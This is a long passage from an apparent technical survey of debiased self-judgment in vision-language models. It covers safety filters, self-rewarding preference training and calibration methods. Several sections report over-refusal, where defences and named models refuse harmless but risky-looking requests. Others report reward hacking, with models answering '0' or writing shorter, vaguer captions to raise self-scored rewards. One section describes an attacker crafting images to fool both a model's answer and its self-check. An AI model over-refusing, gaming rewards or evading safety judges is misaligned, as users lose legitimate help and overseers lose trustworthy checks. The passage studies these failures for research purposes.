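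In Yang and colleagues' test, ECSO misclassified 14.6% of safe answers as unsafe on InstructBLIP, possibly because the model answers "yes" too readily. FGSD can compensate for such a bias because it sets a separate threshold for each model, while ECSO uses the plain "yes" or "no". Yang and colleagues report no attack results for ECSO on InstructBLIP.

However, a false alarm does less harm under ECSO because the user still gets an answer based on the caption. When Gou and colleagues replaced this answer with a fixed refusal, LLaVA-1.5's MME score fell from 1,865 to 1,847. The loss was small because false alarms were rare, at 0% to 4.6% across five models and three ordinary benchmarks. The loss could be larger with more borderline questions.

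### Why FGSD had no false alarms

Yang and colleagues report a misclassification rate of zero for FGSD on all three models, meaning that it flagged none of 1,000 safe responses. This is unsurprising because the threshold was the highest score among 1,000 earlier responses. If a new safe response comes from the same kind of prompt as those, all 1,001 are equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has only a 1/1,001 chance, or about 0.1%, of exceeding the threshold.

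In a fresh test of 1,000 such responses, the chance of no false alarms is one half, because the highest score among all 2,000 responses is equally likely to be in either set. Rounding the threshold up raises this chance. Even without the rounding, a judge whose scores were unrelated to safety could therefore easily have a false-alarm rate of zero. But it would miss almost every harmful answer, and FGSD clearly did not.

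Zero wrongful refusals in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary requests a day could wrongly refuse about 3,000 of them.

Setting the threshold at the maximum also means that one odd but safe sentence can raise it, which lets through every harmful sentence below the new level. Generating more safe responses can raise the maximum but never lower it. A developer could instead accept a few false alarms, for example five in 1,000, and report how many more harmful answers the judge catches at that setting.

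A model that rarely flags safe inputs can still miss many unsafe ones. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested models on sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly flagged about 1% of the safe sets but caught 40% of the unsafe ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 71% of the unsafe sets and wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe ones.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

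Over-refusal means declining a request that the model could safely answer. The prompts in Yang and colleagues' test came from collections of everyday photographs, film stills, landmarks and visual questions, which rarely resemble dangerous requests. A better test would include harmless questions that do, such as how to sharpen the knife in a photograph or which cleaning products in a cupboard are unsafe to mix. *SARSteer* (2025) shows that, in models that take audio, defences that seemed to cause little over-refusal on ordinary requests caused much more when the harmless requests partly resembled harmful ones.

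Something similar happens when text-only models check their own answers. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one such defence, Self-Exam, on six open models. The table averages the results across these models and, for harmless requests, counts only full refusals.

| Outcome | No defence | Self-Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Borderline harmless requests refused | 4.5% | 12.8% |
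| Unsafe requests accepted | 18.5% | 16.8% |

The refusal rate for borderline harmless requests nearly tripled, while the safety benefit was small. FGSD might do better because, unlike Self-Exam, it has a threshold based on safe responses, but testing only ordinary requests would have missed most of the problem.

Results for vision-language models are more favourable on this point. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), having models check and revise their own answers added little over-refusal, but blocked fewer attacks than the other two defences tested. *Safe responses matter* (2026) also favours judging answers, because safeguards that look only at the user's input can reject a risky-looking request that would have received a harmless answer. FGSD judges the answer, so it should pass a sentence about holding a knife at the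 correct angle to a sharpening stone, however risky the question sounds.

MOSSBench is a suitable test for FGSD. It contains 300 harmless requests with text or images that make them look unsafe. In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-4o refused 21.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 34.8%. Another model's refusal rate fell from 24.6% to 19.7% after it was trained to ask the user a question when the situation was unclear.

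Older tests may be too easy for current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, the source of the borderline requests in the table above. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in the newer FalseReject.

Sometimes the right response is a partial answer with a warning, rather than a full answer or a refusal. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe images that contained written requests for dangerous or illegal help. They wanted the models to warn about the text without repeating its dangerous details. GPT-5-Nano did this most often, but only 12.9% of the time. GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the requests, while GPT-5 answered 97% directly.

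FGSD is designed to discard the whole answer when it flags one sentence, so it can't keep the unflagged sentences. But it already identifies which sentence exceeded the threshold, so software could remove only that sentence and add a warning. This would work better for a description with one risky detail than for a set of instructions, where the remaining steps could still be dangerous.

### When one image misleads the writer and the judge

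FGSD uses the same model to write and to judge, so an input that causes a harmful answer may also prevent the model from recognising the harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software security, where a model that introduces a flaw may also fail to detect or test for it. The protection depends on how often the two failures occur together. Suppose an attack produces harmful answers 70% of the time and the judge misses 10% of harmful answers overall. If the failures are independent, 7% of attacks get through, but this rises to 42% if the attack raises the judge's miss rate to 60%.

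Gou and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, because the images that made models answer malicious questions did not appear to weaken the models' judgments. But nobody had designed those images to mislead the judge. An attacker who knows that the model will check its own answer can try to influence both the answer and the check.

Reading the model's internal state may not solve this, because a mistaken judgment can be just as easy to detect there as a correct one. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, found that in three vision-language models a linear classifier could predict the model's safety verdict from its hidden state, including when the verdict was wrong.

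The debiasing formula could make such an attack slightly more effective. Suppose a harmful sentence normally scores 23 with or without the image, above the threshold of 22.4. A misleading image lowers the score with the image to 21 but can't affect the blind score, which is computed without it. The debiased score is then 1.1 × 21 − 0.1 × 23 = 20.8. This is lower than the 21 from plain self-judgment because the formula subtracts part of the blind score, even though that score correctly indicates danger.

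An alternative is to give the blind score its own threshold and replace the answer if either score is too high. The score computed with the image could catch advice to drink bleach, and the blind score could catch instructions that are harmful in any setting. This would probably cause more false alarms, since the text-only judges in *HazardArena* wrongly flagged about twice as many safe scenes as judges that also received the image. Yang and colleagues do not test this rule.

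## Training a model on preferences it scored itself

DSGD and FGSD add judgments every time the model answers. Debiased Self-Rewarding (DSR) makes these judgments during training instead. The model scores its own sentences once, and software uses the scores to build preference pairs, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response to the same prompt. Training on these pairs makes the model favour the preferred responses, and afterwards it can answer at its normal speed.

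### Building the pairs

Yang and colleagues build pairs from two kinds of prompt, questions about an image and requests to describe it in detail:

1. The model writes five candidates for the next sentence and scores them, with the same search settings as DSGD and the same α of 1.
2. Software adds the highest-scoring sentence to the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one to the dispreferred response.
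3. The model writes new candidates that continue from the chosen sentences, and the loop repeats until the responses are complete.
4. The model judges each complete response. Software removes preferred responses that do not get a "yes" and dispreferred responses that do.

In the earlier kitchen example, the true sentence about the cat in the sink had the highest debiased score, 21, and the false one about a kettle on the stove had the lowest, 17. The preferred response would therefore begin with the cat sentence and the rejected response with the kettle sentence. The microwave sentence, which is also false but scored 19, would appear in neither.

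The check in step 4 is useful because the best of five candidates can still be false. It uses the model's plain answer, without a blind score, and counts only "yes" as correct, so a "maybe" removes a preferred response but keeps a dispreferred one. But the same model makes both judgments, so if it accepts a sentence that mentions a microwave that isn't there, it may well accept the same error in the whole response.

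### How DPO uses a pair

Yang and colleagues train on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The usual method before DPO was to train a separate reward model on people's preferences, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward. DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly. For a preferred response w and a dispreferred response l, the loss is:

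loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l))])

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model gives the two responses, and π_ref(w) and π_ref(l) are the probabilities from the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. Yang and colleagues write α instead of β, but this α is unrelated to the contrast strength.

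Suppose each response in the kitchen pair is a single sentence and β is 0.1. With invented log-probabilities, training might have this effect:

| | Cat (preferred) | Kettle (dispreferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability in the reference model | −12 | −8 |
| Log-probability after some training | −10 | −11 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |

Before training, both changes are zero, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After training, the margin inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. The kettle sentence was about 55 times as probable as the cat sentence before training, but the cat sentence is now 2.7 times as probable as the kettle sentence.

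The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the cat sentence's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the kettle sentence's by 6, the loss would also be 0.47, although the model would have become less likely to write either sentence. The probability of the preferred responses is therefore worth tracking during training.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss from the goal of earning a high reward r while staying close to the reference model. The best model for this goal gives a response y the probability:

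π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of preferences, gives the probability that w is preferred to l as σ(r(w) − r(l)). Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the expression inside the DPO loss. The language model's own probabilities replace a separate reward model.

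### Pairs with the wrong label

DPO uses only the order of the two responses in each pair. A pair whose debiased scores differ by 0.1 has the same loss as one whose scores differ by 10, even though the judge is more likely to have misordered the close pair.

DPO also weights each pair in proportion to 1 − σ(margin), so it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks contrary to their labels. In the kitchen example, this weight falls from 0.50 to 0.38 as the model learns the pair. If the margin had moved to −0.5 instead, the weight would have risen to 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weighting could cause a model's output to degenerate. But when the judge has labelled a pair wrongly, the weighting strengthens the push towards the worse response for as long as the model ranks the better one higher.

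Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, reduce this effect with a different loss:

loss = [1 − σ(margin)^q] / q

When q is close to 0, this loss is almost the same as DPO's. At q = 1, training is slower, but pairs with large negative margins get much less weight. At a margin of −3, for example, the weight is 0.05, compared with 0.95 for DPO.

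Zhang and colleagues created some dispreferred responses by hiding the image from the model, so it had to rely on its language prior. This mislabels some correct responses, because a bear described as brown without the image usually is brown. They checked 100 examples by hand and found that the wrongly labelled pairs generally had smaller margins, so their method raises q when the average margin is small. A simpler precaution for DSR would be to drop pairs whose debiased scores are nearly tied.

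### Results after one round

Yang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for one pass through 6,000 pairs, which took six hours on a single A100 GPU. They also tested a set of 10,000 pairs. In the table, MME perception covers tasks such as recognising objects, and MME cognition covers reasoning. VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

| Measure | Original model | DSR, 6,000 pairs | DSR, 10,000 pairs |
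|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S (lower is better) | 48.8 | 27.1 | 25.8 |
| CHAIR_I (lower is better) | 14.9 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| MME perception | 1,510.7 | 1,500.6 | 1,508.2 |
| MME cognition | 348.2 | 379.2 | 380.5 |
| VizWiz | 50.0 | 54.2 | 55.0 |

DSR reduced CHAIR_S by 44% with 6,000 pairs, but most of this reduction remained when Yang and colleagues left out the debiasing. POPE improved much less, perhaps because the original model already answered direct questions about objects fairly well. The gain in MME came entirely from cognition. Perception fell slightly in both runs, so Yang and colleagues are wrong that the 10,000-pair run matched or beat the original model on every measure.

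DSR had a lower CHAIR_S than RLHF-V, which learns from human corrections and scored 29.7. But RLAIF-V, which learns from the feedback of other open models, scored lower still, at 21.2. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that DSR outperforms every method they compared it with.

The effect was also much smaller on VILA, a stronger model. CHAIR_S fell from 31.0 to 28.5, or about 12 captions in 500, which could be partly due to chance. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes to find, and when it judges its own output, it may be more likely to accept those that remain. VILA's VizWiz score still rose from 57.8 to 61.0.

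Yang and colleagues report neither the length of DSR's captions nor how many real objects they mention. Some of the reduction in CHAIR could therefore come from captions that are shorter or mention fewer objects.

### Adding an outside score

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, use a similar procedure, CSR, but include a CLIP score for the match between sentence and image. The reward for each sentence is:

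R = λ × CLIP score + (1 − λ) × probability of the sentence

The second term is the probability the model gave the sentence while writing it, so CSR does not prompt the model for a judgment. In Liu and colleagues' tests, probabilities from captioning were only a weak sign of accuracy. CSR adds up the rewards in each response, pairs the response that has the highest total with the one that has the lowest, and trains the model on these pairs with DPO. It then repeats the process with the updated model on the same roughly 13,000 images and prompts.

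Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.9 and reduced CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 48.8 to 21.0 after three rounds. With λ at 0.1, CHAIR_S was 40.8, so the reduction depended heavily on CLIP. But on their overall average of ten benchmarks, combining CLIP with the model's probability scored 72.4, higher than CLIP alone (67.5) or the model's probability alone (68.5). The original model scored 66.6.

The printed formula puts CLIP's score on a scale of 0 to 100 and the probability on a scale of 0 to 1. The rewards that Zhou and colleagues report are only about 0.5, so their software must have scaled the scores differently. Anyone reusing the method should check the scaling before choosing λ.

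DSR's advantage over CSR is doubtful. Yang and colleagues list CSR's CHAIR_S as 30.6, which is worse than DSR's 27.1. But Zhou and colleagues report 26.6 for CSR after just one round, and both papers give the same score for the original model. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference, although the two papers share several authors. On VILA, they compare DSR's 28.5 with CSR's first-round score of 29.2, but CSR reached 28.0 after three rounds.

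Zhou and colleagues also tested a simpler form of self-rewarding, in which LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote two responses and picked the better one. This lowered CHAIR_S to 24.0 without CLIP or a blind score. The test used CSR's training set-up and more than twice as many examples as DSR's main run. It therefore shows that a simple self-rewarding method can match DSR's main result with more data, but not that DSR's scores are worse.

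### Searching ahead before choosing a pair

Like DSGD, DSR ignores what a sentence may lead the model to write next. OSCAR, the training method of Chen and colleagues, looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a different way to continue the caption. The search repeatedly extends a promising branch by several candidate sentences, completes the caption from there, and uses the result to update the values of the earlier sentences. To decide which sentence to explore next, it calculates:

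priority = Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the sentence's estimated value, p is its length-adjusted probability, N is the number of visits to the point before it, and n is the number of visits to the sentence. The second term favours sentences that the search has rarely tried, and c sets the weight of that term.

Two rewards determine a sentence's value. The process reward is the self-judgment score from Chen and colleagues' reversed question, which asks whether the sentence mentions absent objects. For the outcome reward, software compares every object in the completed caption with the dataset's labels. If any object is missing from the labels, this reward is zero. Otherwise, the model rates the caption's logic, fluency and repetition from 0 to 10, and OSCAR divides the rating by 10.

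Suppose "A cat is asleep in the sink" has a process reward of 0.9, but the completed caption mentions a food bowl that isn't there. The sentence's value is then 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. "Light comes in through the window" has a process reward of 0.8 and leads to a caption without false objects, which the model rates 7 out of 10. Its value is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so the search ranks it higher.

OSCAR pairs the best complete caption with the worst. It also pairs sentences along the best path with their worst alternatives, which yields 120,000 pairs per round, 20 times as many as in DSR's main run. Chen and colleagues ran three rounds and built new pairs with the updated model each time. The table shows CHAIR_S after each round and the results for CSR.

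| Round | CSR, 7B | CSR, 13B | OSCAR, 7B | OSCAR, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 48.3 | 49.0 | 44.8 |
| 1 | 26.6 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 36.0 | 28.6 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 27.4 | – | – |
| 5 | 18.3 | 28.0 | – | – |

OSCAR's result on the 13B model is striking, but dataset labels helped to produce it. Chen and colleagues tested each part of the method on the 7B model with one round of training:

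| Training signal | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.0 |
| Process reward, without tree search | 46.7 |
| Process reward, with tree search | 45.6 |
| Outcome reward, with tree search | 44.0 |
| Both rewards, with tree search | 32.0 |

Without the label check, self-judgment and tree search achieved only 3.4 points of the 17-point reduction. Self-judgment did better in Chen and colleagues' main results, where a baseline with the same process reward, but beam search instead of tree search, reached 38.4. This may reflect more training, since only the ablation specifies a single round. Depending on which result is more typical, the process reward without tree search accounts for a reduction of about 2 to 11 points.

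The label check uses the same MSCOCO categories as CHAIR, so OSCAR partly trains the model on what the test measures. AMBER has its own labels, which makes it a more independent test. On AMBER, the share of the 7B model's responses containing a hallucination fell from 31.2% to 17.2%. But the share of real objects that its captions covered also fell, from 49.6% to 45.7%, and the 13B model's coverage fell from 50.9% to 47.6%, so some of the improvement came with less complete captions.

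Chen and colleagues also give a reason to train a model on its own captions rather than a stronger model's. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 captions by Qwen3-VL-8B doubled its hallucination rate on AMBER to 62.7%. Fine-tuning it on the same number of its own captions, chosen by OSCAR, reduced the rate to 15.4%, while its unselected captions had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues argue that the stronger model describes small details that LLaVA cannot see, so LLaVA learns to guess. More detailed captions also give a model more chances to make mistakes, which could explain part of the increase.

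### Why mistakes can grow over several rounds

DSR scores all its pairs before training begins, so the judge stays the same throughout. If the updated model scores the pairs for another round, training has changed how it judges responses as well as how it writes them, and mistakes common to both can become stronger.

Most experiments on this problem use text-only models and maths questions. A common self-generated reward is majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times and gets a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what happens to the probability p of the most common answer. If the model fully adapts to the reward in each round, the new probability is:

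p_new = p × exp(1/β) / [p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p]

β again limits how far the model moves. If p starts at 60% and β is 1, p rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also includes a proof that majority voting pushes the favoured answer's probability towards 1, even when it is wrong.

He and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident answers. On 22 of the problems, training reinforced the model's original answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, training changed whether the answer was correct.

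The equivalent in image descriptions is a model mentioning a microwave that isn't in the image and then judging that it is there. Wang and Lai's tests showed that this is common. Self-judged training can suppress hallucinations that the model judges to be false, but it may reinforce those it judges to be true.

### Higher scores without better answers

A model can also earn higher scores by changing how it answers. He et al. compared five self-generated rewards on about 17,000 maths problems. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, because each extra token lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and a reward called self-certainty got worse more slowly.

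CSR's reward also includes the total probability of each sentence, so it could favour short sentences. Over five rounds, the 7B model's average caption length fell from 89 to 82, while the 13B model's rose from 90 to 102. CLIP's large weight in the reward may have kept captions from becoming much shorter.

A reward for accuracy can encourage vague answers such as "There are some things on the counter", which are hard to get wrong but not very useful. Debiasing may help, because the model can find such a sentence plausible without the image. In a made-up example, if the vague sentence scored 20 both with and without the image, and a specific, true sentence scored 19 with it and 15 without it, their debiased scores at α = 1 would be 20 and 23. Yang and colleagues do not test whether DSR makes captions vaguer.

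Rewards based on stated confidence can have a similar effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after 500 training steps with a flawed reward. The model withheld educated guesses, and its confidence ratings had mostly converged on 70, so they no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones.

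*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) contains a more extreme example. After 846 steps of training with majority voting, another small Qwen model gave "0" as its final answer to two unrelated science questions, even though its reasoning included the correct answers. It earned the full reward because all its attempts ended in "0".

### Why more training data can cause collapse

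He and colleagues found that majority voting initially improved accuracy about as much as training with correct answers, but later the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, this happened after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

Surprisingly, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed, though all were trained for 600 steps. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour.

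Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more precise explanation. Some of the changes made during training affect a single problem, while others affect all of them, such as a preference for short answers or for the number 0. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training, but every problem can still reinforce a shared habit. In a simplified model with two possible answers per problem, collapse begins at roughly this number of problems:

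N = 2.6 / (λ²G)

Here λ measures how strongly the shared habit affects each problem, and G is larger when the model is less certain at the start. If λ is 0.1 and the model initially gives its preferred answers a probability of 62%, G is 0.51 and the limit is about 500 problems. Halving λ raises the limit to about 2,000. If λ is 0.1 and the starting probability is 73%, the limit is about 4,500. Above 79%, the simplified model does not collapse for any number of problems.

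Ding then trained a small neural network on its own majority votes. Removing the shared part prevented collapse, and restoring it made the collapse return. These limits do not directly apply to DSR, which uses fixed pairs and a different kind of reward. CSR used about 13,000 examples for five rounds without collapsing, so a large dataset alone is not enough to cause collapse.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) similarly focuses on whether the errors in a reward are correlated across a batch of examples. A judge's random mistakes can partly cancel out, but if it accepts plausible objects too easily in every image, those mistakes all push the model in the same direction. The blind score is meant to correct this second kind of error, so debiasing may be more valuable in training than in choosing a single sentence.

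### Ways to keep the reward useful

One remedy is to separate the judge from the model being trained. *Co-rewarding* (2025) greatly reduced collapse by taking the reward from answers to rephrased versions of the question, from a source separate from the current model, or from both. DSR could apply the same idea over several rounds by keeping the original model as the judge. The judge would still have its original blind spots, but training could not make them worse.

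Another option is to reward the model on tasks that are easier to check than to do. In experiments by He and colleagues, models wrote arithmetic expressions to reach a target number, then judged their own solutions. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit their weaknesses, but later recovered while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Models trained to follow instructions worked with both judging prompts tested, while the base model worked with only one. Checking whether an image contains a microwave is also easier than describing the whole scene, but unlike checking arithmetic, it depends on how well the model recognizes what is in the image.

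*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) separates visual perception from reasoning. The model first writes a self-contained description of the visual information, which it can check itself, and then reasons from it. Each stage gets its own reward. This improved visual reasoning and reduced both hallucinations and answers based on language shortcuts.

Encouraging variety is less reliable. Ding tested a bonus for using the possible answers equally often across a batch. The bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but another shared pattern replaced that one, and accuracy still suffered.

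### When to stop

The model's own score cannot show when to stop, because it can keep rising during a collapse. A developer can instead set aside a few hundred labelled images and use them only for testing. Several changes are warning signs:

| Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Scores rise, but accuracy on labelled images does not | Training is exploiting mistakes in the judge |
| Captions become shorter or mention fewer real objects | Leaving things out has become an easy way to score well |
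| Captions of different images repeat the same phrases or objects | A shared habit is spreading |
| The five candidate sentences become nearly identical | The judge has few real choices left |

For DSR, the most direct test of whether the judge still helps is to compare the accuracy of the highest-scoring of five candidates with that of one chosen at random. If the highest-scoring candidate is no more accurate, another round of training has no useful signal. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) sets a similar condition for training with majority votes, which must remain more accurate than the model's individual answers in every round.

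A developer should also stop training and return to the previous version of the model if coverage of real objects falls by more than an agreed amount. CHAIR alone would not reveal such a drop. On OSCAR's 7B model, CHAIR_S improved in every round, but coverage after the first round was 3.6 percentage points lower than before training.

One or two rounds may be enough. In the four CSR and OSCAR runs, the first round produced between 61% and 79% of the total reduction in CHAIR_S. Later rounds often reduced it by only one or two more points. With 500 captions and a CHAIR_S near 20, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, though testing both versions on the same images narrows it somewhat.

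Before a longer run with majority voting, a short trial can show how soon a model is likely to collapse. He et al. used settings that speed up collapse and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. The seven models they tested took 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training with correct answers. A real run should stop much earlier, since almost all the rewards are wrong by that point.

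## Applying the idea to text-only language models

Yang and colleagues ran no text-only experiments. Every model they tested takes images, and they compute the blind score by leaving the image out. A text-only model can also judge its own answers, as Kadavath and colleagues showed with P(True). To debias those judgments, a developer has to decide which part of the prompt counts as the evidence and whether software can remove it.

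### What to withhold

For a summary, the natural choice is the source document. Suppose a news article reports that a council voted to close a library in March and that a clinic will move into the building. The model judges three summary sentences, once with the article and once without it. With invented log-odds and α = 1, the scores might be:

| Summary sentence | Supported by the article? | With the article | Without it | Debiased score |
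|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council is closing the library to save money. | No | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| A clinic will move into the library. | Yes | 1.8 | −1.0 | 4.6 |
| The library will close in May. | No | −1.5 | 0.2 | −3.2 |

The article gives no reason for the closure, but councils often close libraries to save money, so the model scores the first sentence almost as highly without the article as with it. The plain score ranks that sentence first, while the debiased score favours the clinic sentence, which is hard to believe without the article.

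The prompt should ask whether the article supports the sentence, not whether the sentence is accurate. A summary may add a true fact that is missing from the article, and a model that learned the fact in training could call it accurate. The blind score also helps, because the article adds little support for such a fact.

Some systems answer questions by searching for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt. A developer can compute the blind score by giving the model only the question, so the score measures what the model learned in training. That knowledge may be more accurate than the passages. Suppose the correct answer has a log-odds of 3 without any passage, and an outdated web page lowers it to 1. Plain self-judgment would still accept the answer, but debiased self-judgment would reject it because the score is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. The correction therefore suits systems whose passages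 are more reliable than the model's memory.

A closed-book factual question, which the model answers from memory, has no obvious blind condition because the evidence and the prior are both stored in the model's parameters. No change to the prompt removes the evidence but keeps the prior.

Withholding the question doesn't solve this. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Without the question, the judge can only assess whether "Sydney" sounds like an answer to something. The blind score might penalise "Sydney" slightly because it is a more common name than "Canberra", but the mistake comes from associating Sydney with Australia, and that association matters only when the judge has the question.

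### Measuring bias with an empty input

Corrections of this type are older than today's LVLMs. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied how GPT-3 classifies text after a few labelled examples in the prompt. Reversing the order of two example film reviews cut the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 88.5% to 51.3%. The model favoured labels frequent in the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data.

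Their method, contextual calibration, measures this bias by replacing the input with something empty, such as "N/A". In one prompt for classifying reviews, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when an unbiased model would give 50%. The method divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input, then picks the label with the highest result:

corrected score = P(label | input) / P(label | "N/A")

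A review with a 60% probability of being positive gets 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the method classifies it as negative.

With no examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting texts into 14 topics from 22.0% to 59.7%. It made little difference where the model was already accurate. With eight examples, accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.6% to 95.3%. The choice of empty input was not critical. In one test on reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration and between 69.1% and 79.4% with the inputs tested, which included random letters.

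In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction, like removing the blind score in full. But the empty input is the same for every item, so for a yes/no judge, calibration subtracts the same constant from every log-odds. This moves the cut-off and leaves the ranking unchanged. It can correct a judge that answers "yes" too readily, but it can't move the clinic sentence above the one about saving money, because that requires a separate blind score for each sentence.

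For closed-book factual questions, Zhao and colleagues used a partial blind condition that removed only the subject, as in "N/A was born in". Correcting for the model's bias on this prompt raised the largest model's accuracy from 23.5% to 30.1% without examples, but made almost no difference with four examples (62.0% and 61.8%). The correction can offset a general bias toward answering "America", but not an error about a particular person.

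### Comparing an answer with its baseline

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, address a related problem in multiple-choice questions. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the best option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model gives more probability to "Bathtub", which is not among the options, and this leaves less for the rarer phrase. Their solution uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more likely one thing becomes given another:

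PMI score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | short phrase)

The short phrase, "? the answer is:" for this dataset, indicates the type of answer expected but contains no question. Suppose the model gives "Whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.001 and "Puddle" 0.002 after the question, but 0.00001 and 0.0002 after the phrase alone. The question makes "Whirlpool bath" 100 times as likely and "Puddle" only 10 times as likely, so "Whirlpool bath" scores higher despite its lower probability.

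Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, PMI scoring was best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the datasets. On OpenBookQA, a science question set, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. On the easier questions in another science set, however, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the correct answers to these questions, so subtracting an answer's baseline probability removed useful evidence.

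They attribute the gains to removing the competition between different wordings. To test this, they reversed the questions in one dataset so that the model scored the same text for every option. If competition were the main problem, plain probability should have done better on the reversed questions, but it did so for only four of the eight models.

Self-judgment avoids this competition from the start, because the model always scores the words "yes" and "no" and never the candidate's own wording. It still needs a correction for plausibility. The three methods differ as follows:

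| Method | What it scores | What the second prompt leaves out | How much it subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Each label | The input | All of the baseline |
| PMI scoring | The wording of each answer | The question | All of the baseline |
| Debiased self-judgment | "Yes" to a question about a sentence | The image, or a source document | Part of the baseline, set by α |

### Preference for a model's own text

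A judge may also show self-preference bias, favouring text that it wrote or that resembles its own, regardless of the evidence. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model recognised them, the more it favoured them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) instead attributes the bias to familiarity. Judges preferred text with low perplexity, meaning text to which the judge assigns high probability, whether or not they had written it.

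A model's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because those answers may really be better. On tasks with checkable answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that much of this preference was justified. Unjustified preference persisted particularly on problems the judge had answered badly. For tasks without checkable answers, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of three other models as the standard.

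Even a judge's unjustified vote for its own answer may have nothing to do with authorship, because a judge that can't solve a problem may be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for each equally often, it has no preference for its own. Over 37,448 comparisons, the rate of votes for the other model's wrong answer accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

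Results varied widely around that average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, judges' excess preference for their own wrong answers grew with model size, from 3 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 19 for the 72-billion-parameter version. In a repeat of the 2024 summarisation experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points *less* than other models' weaker summaries.

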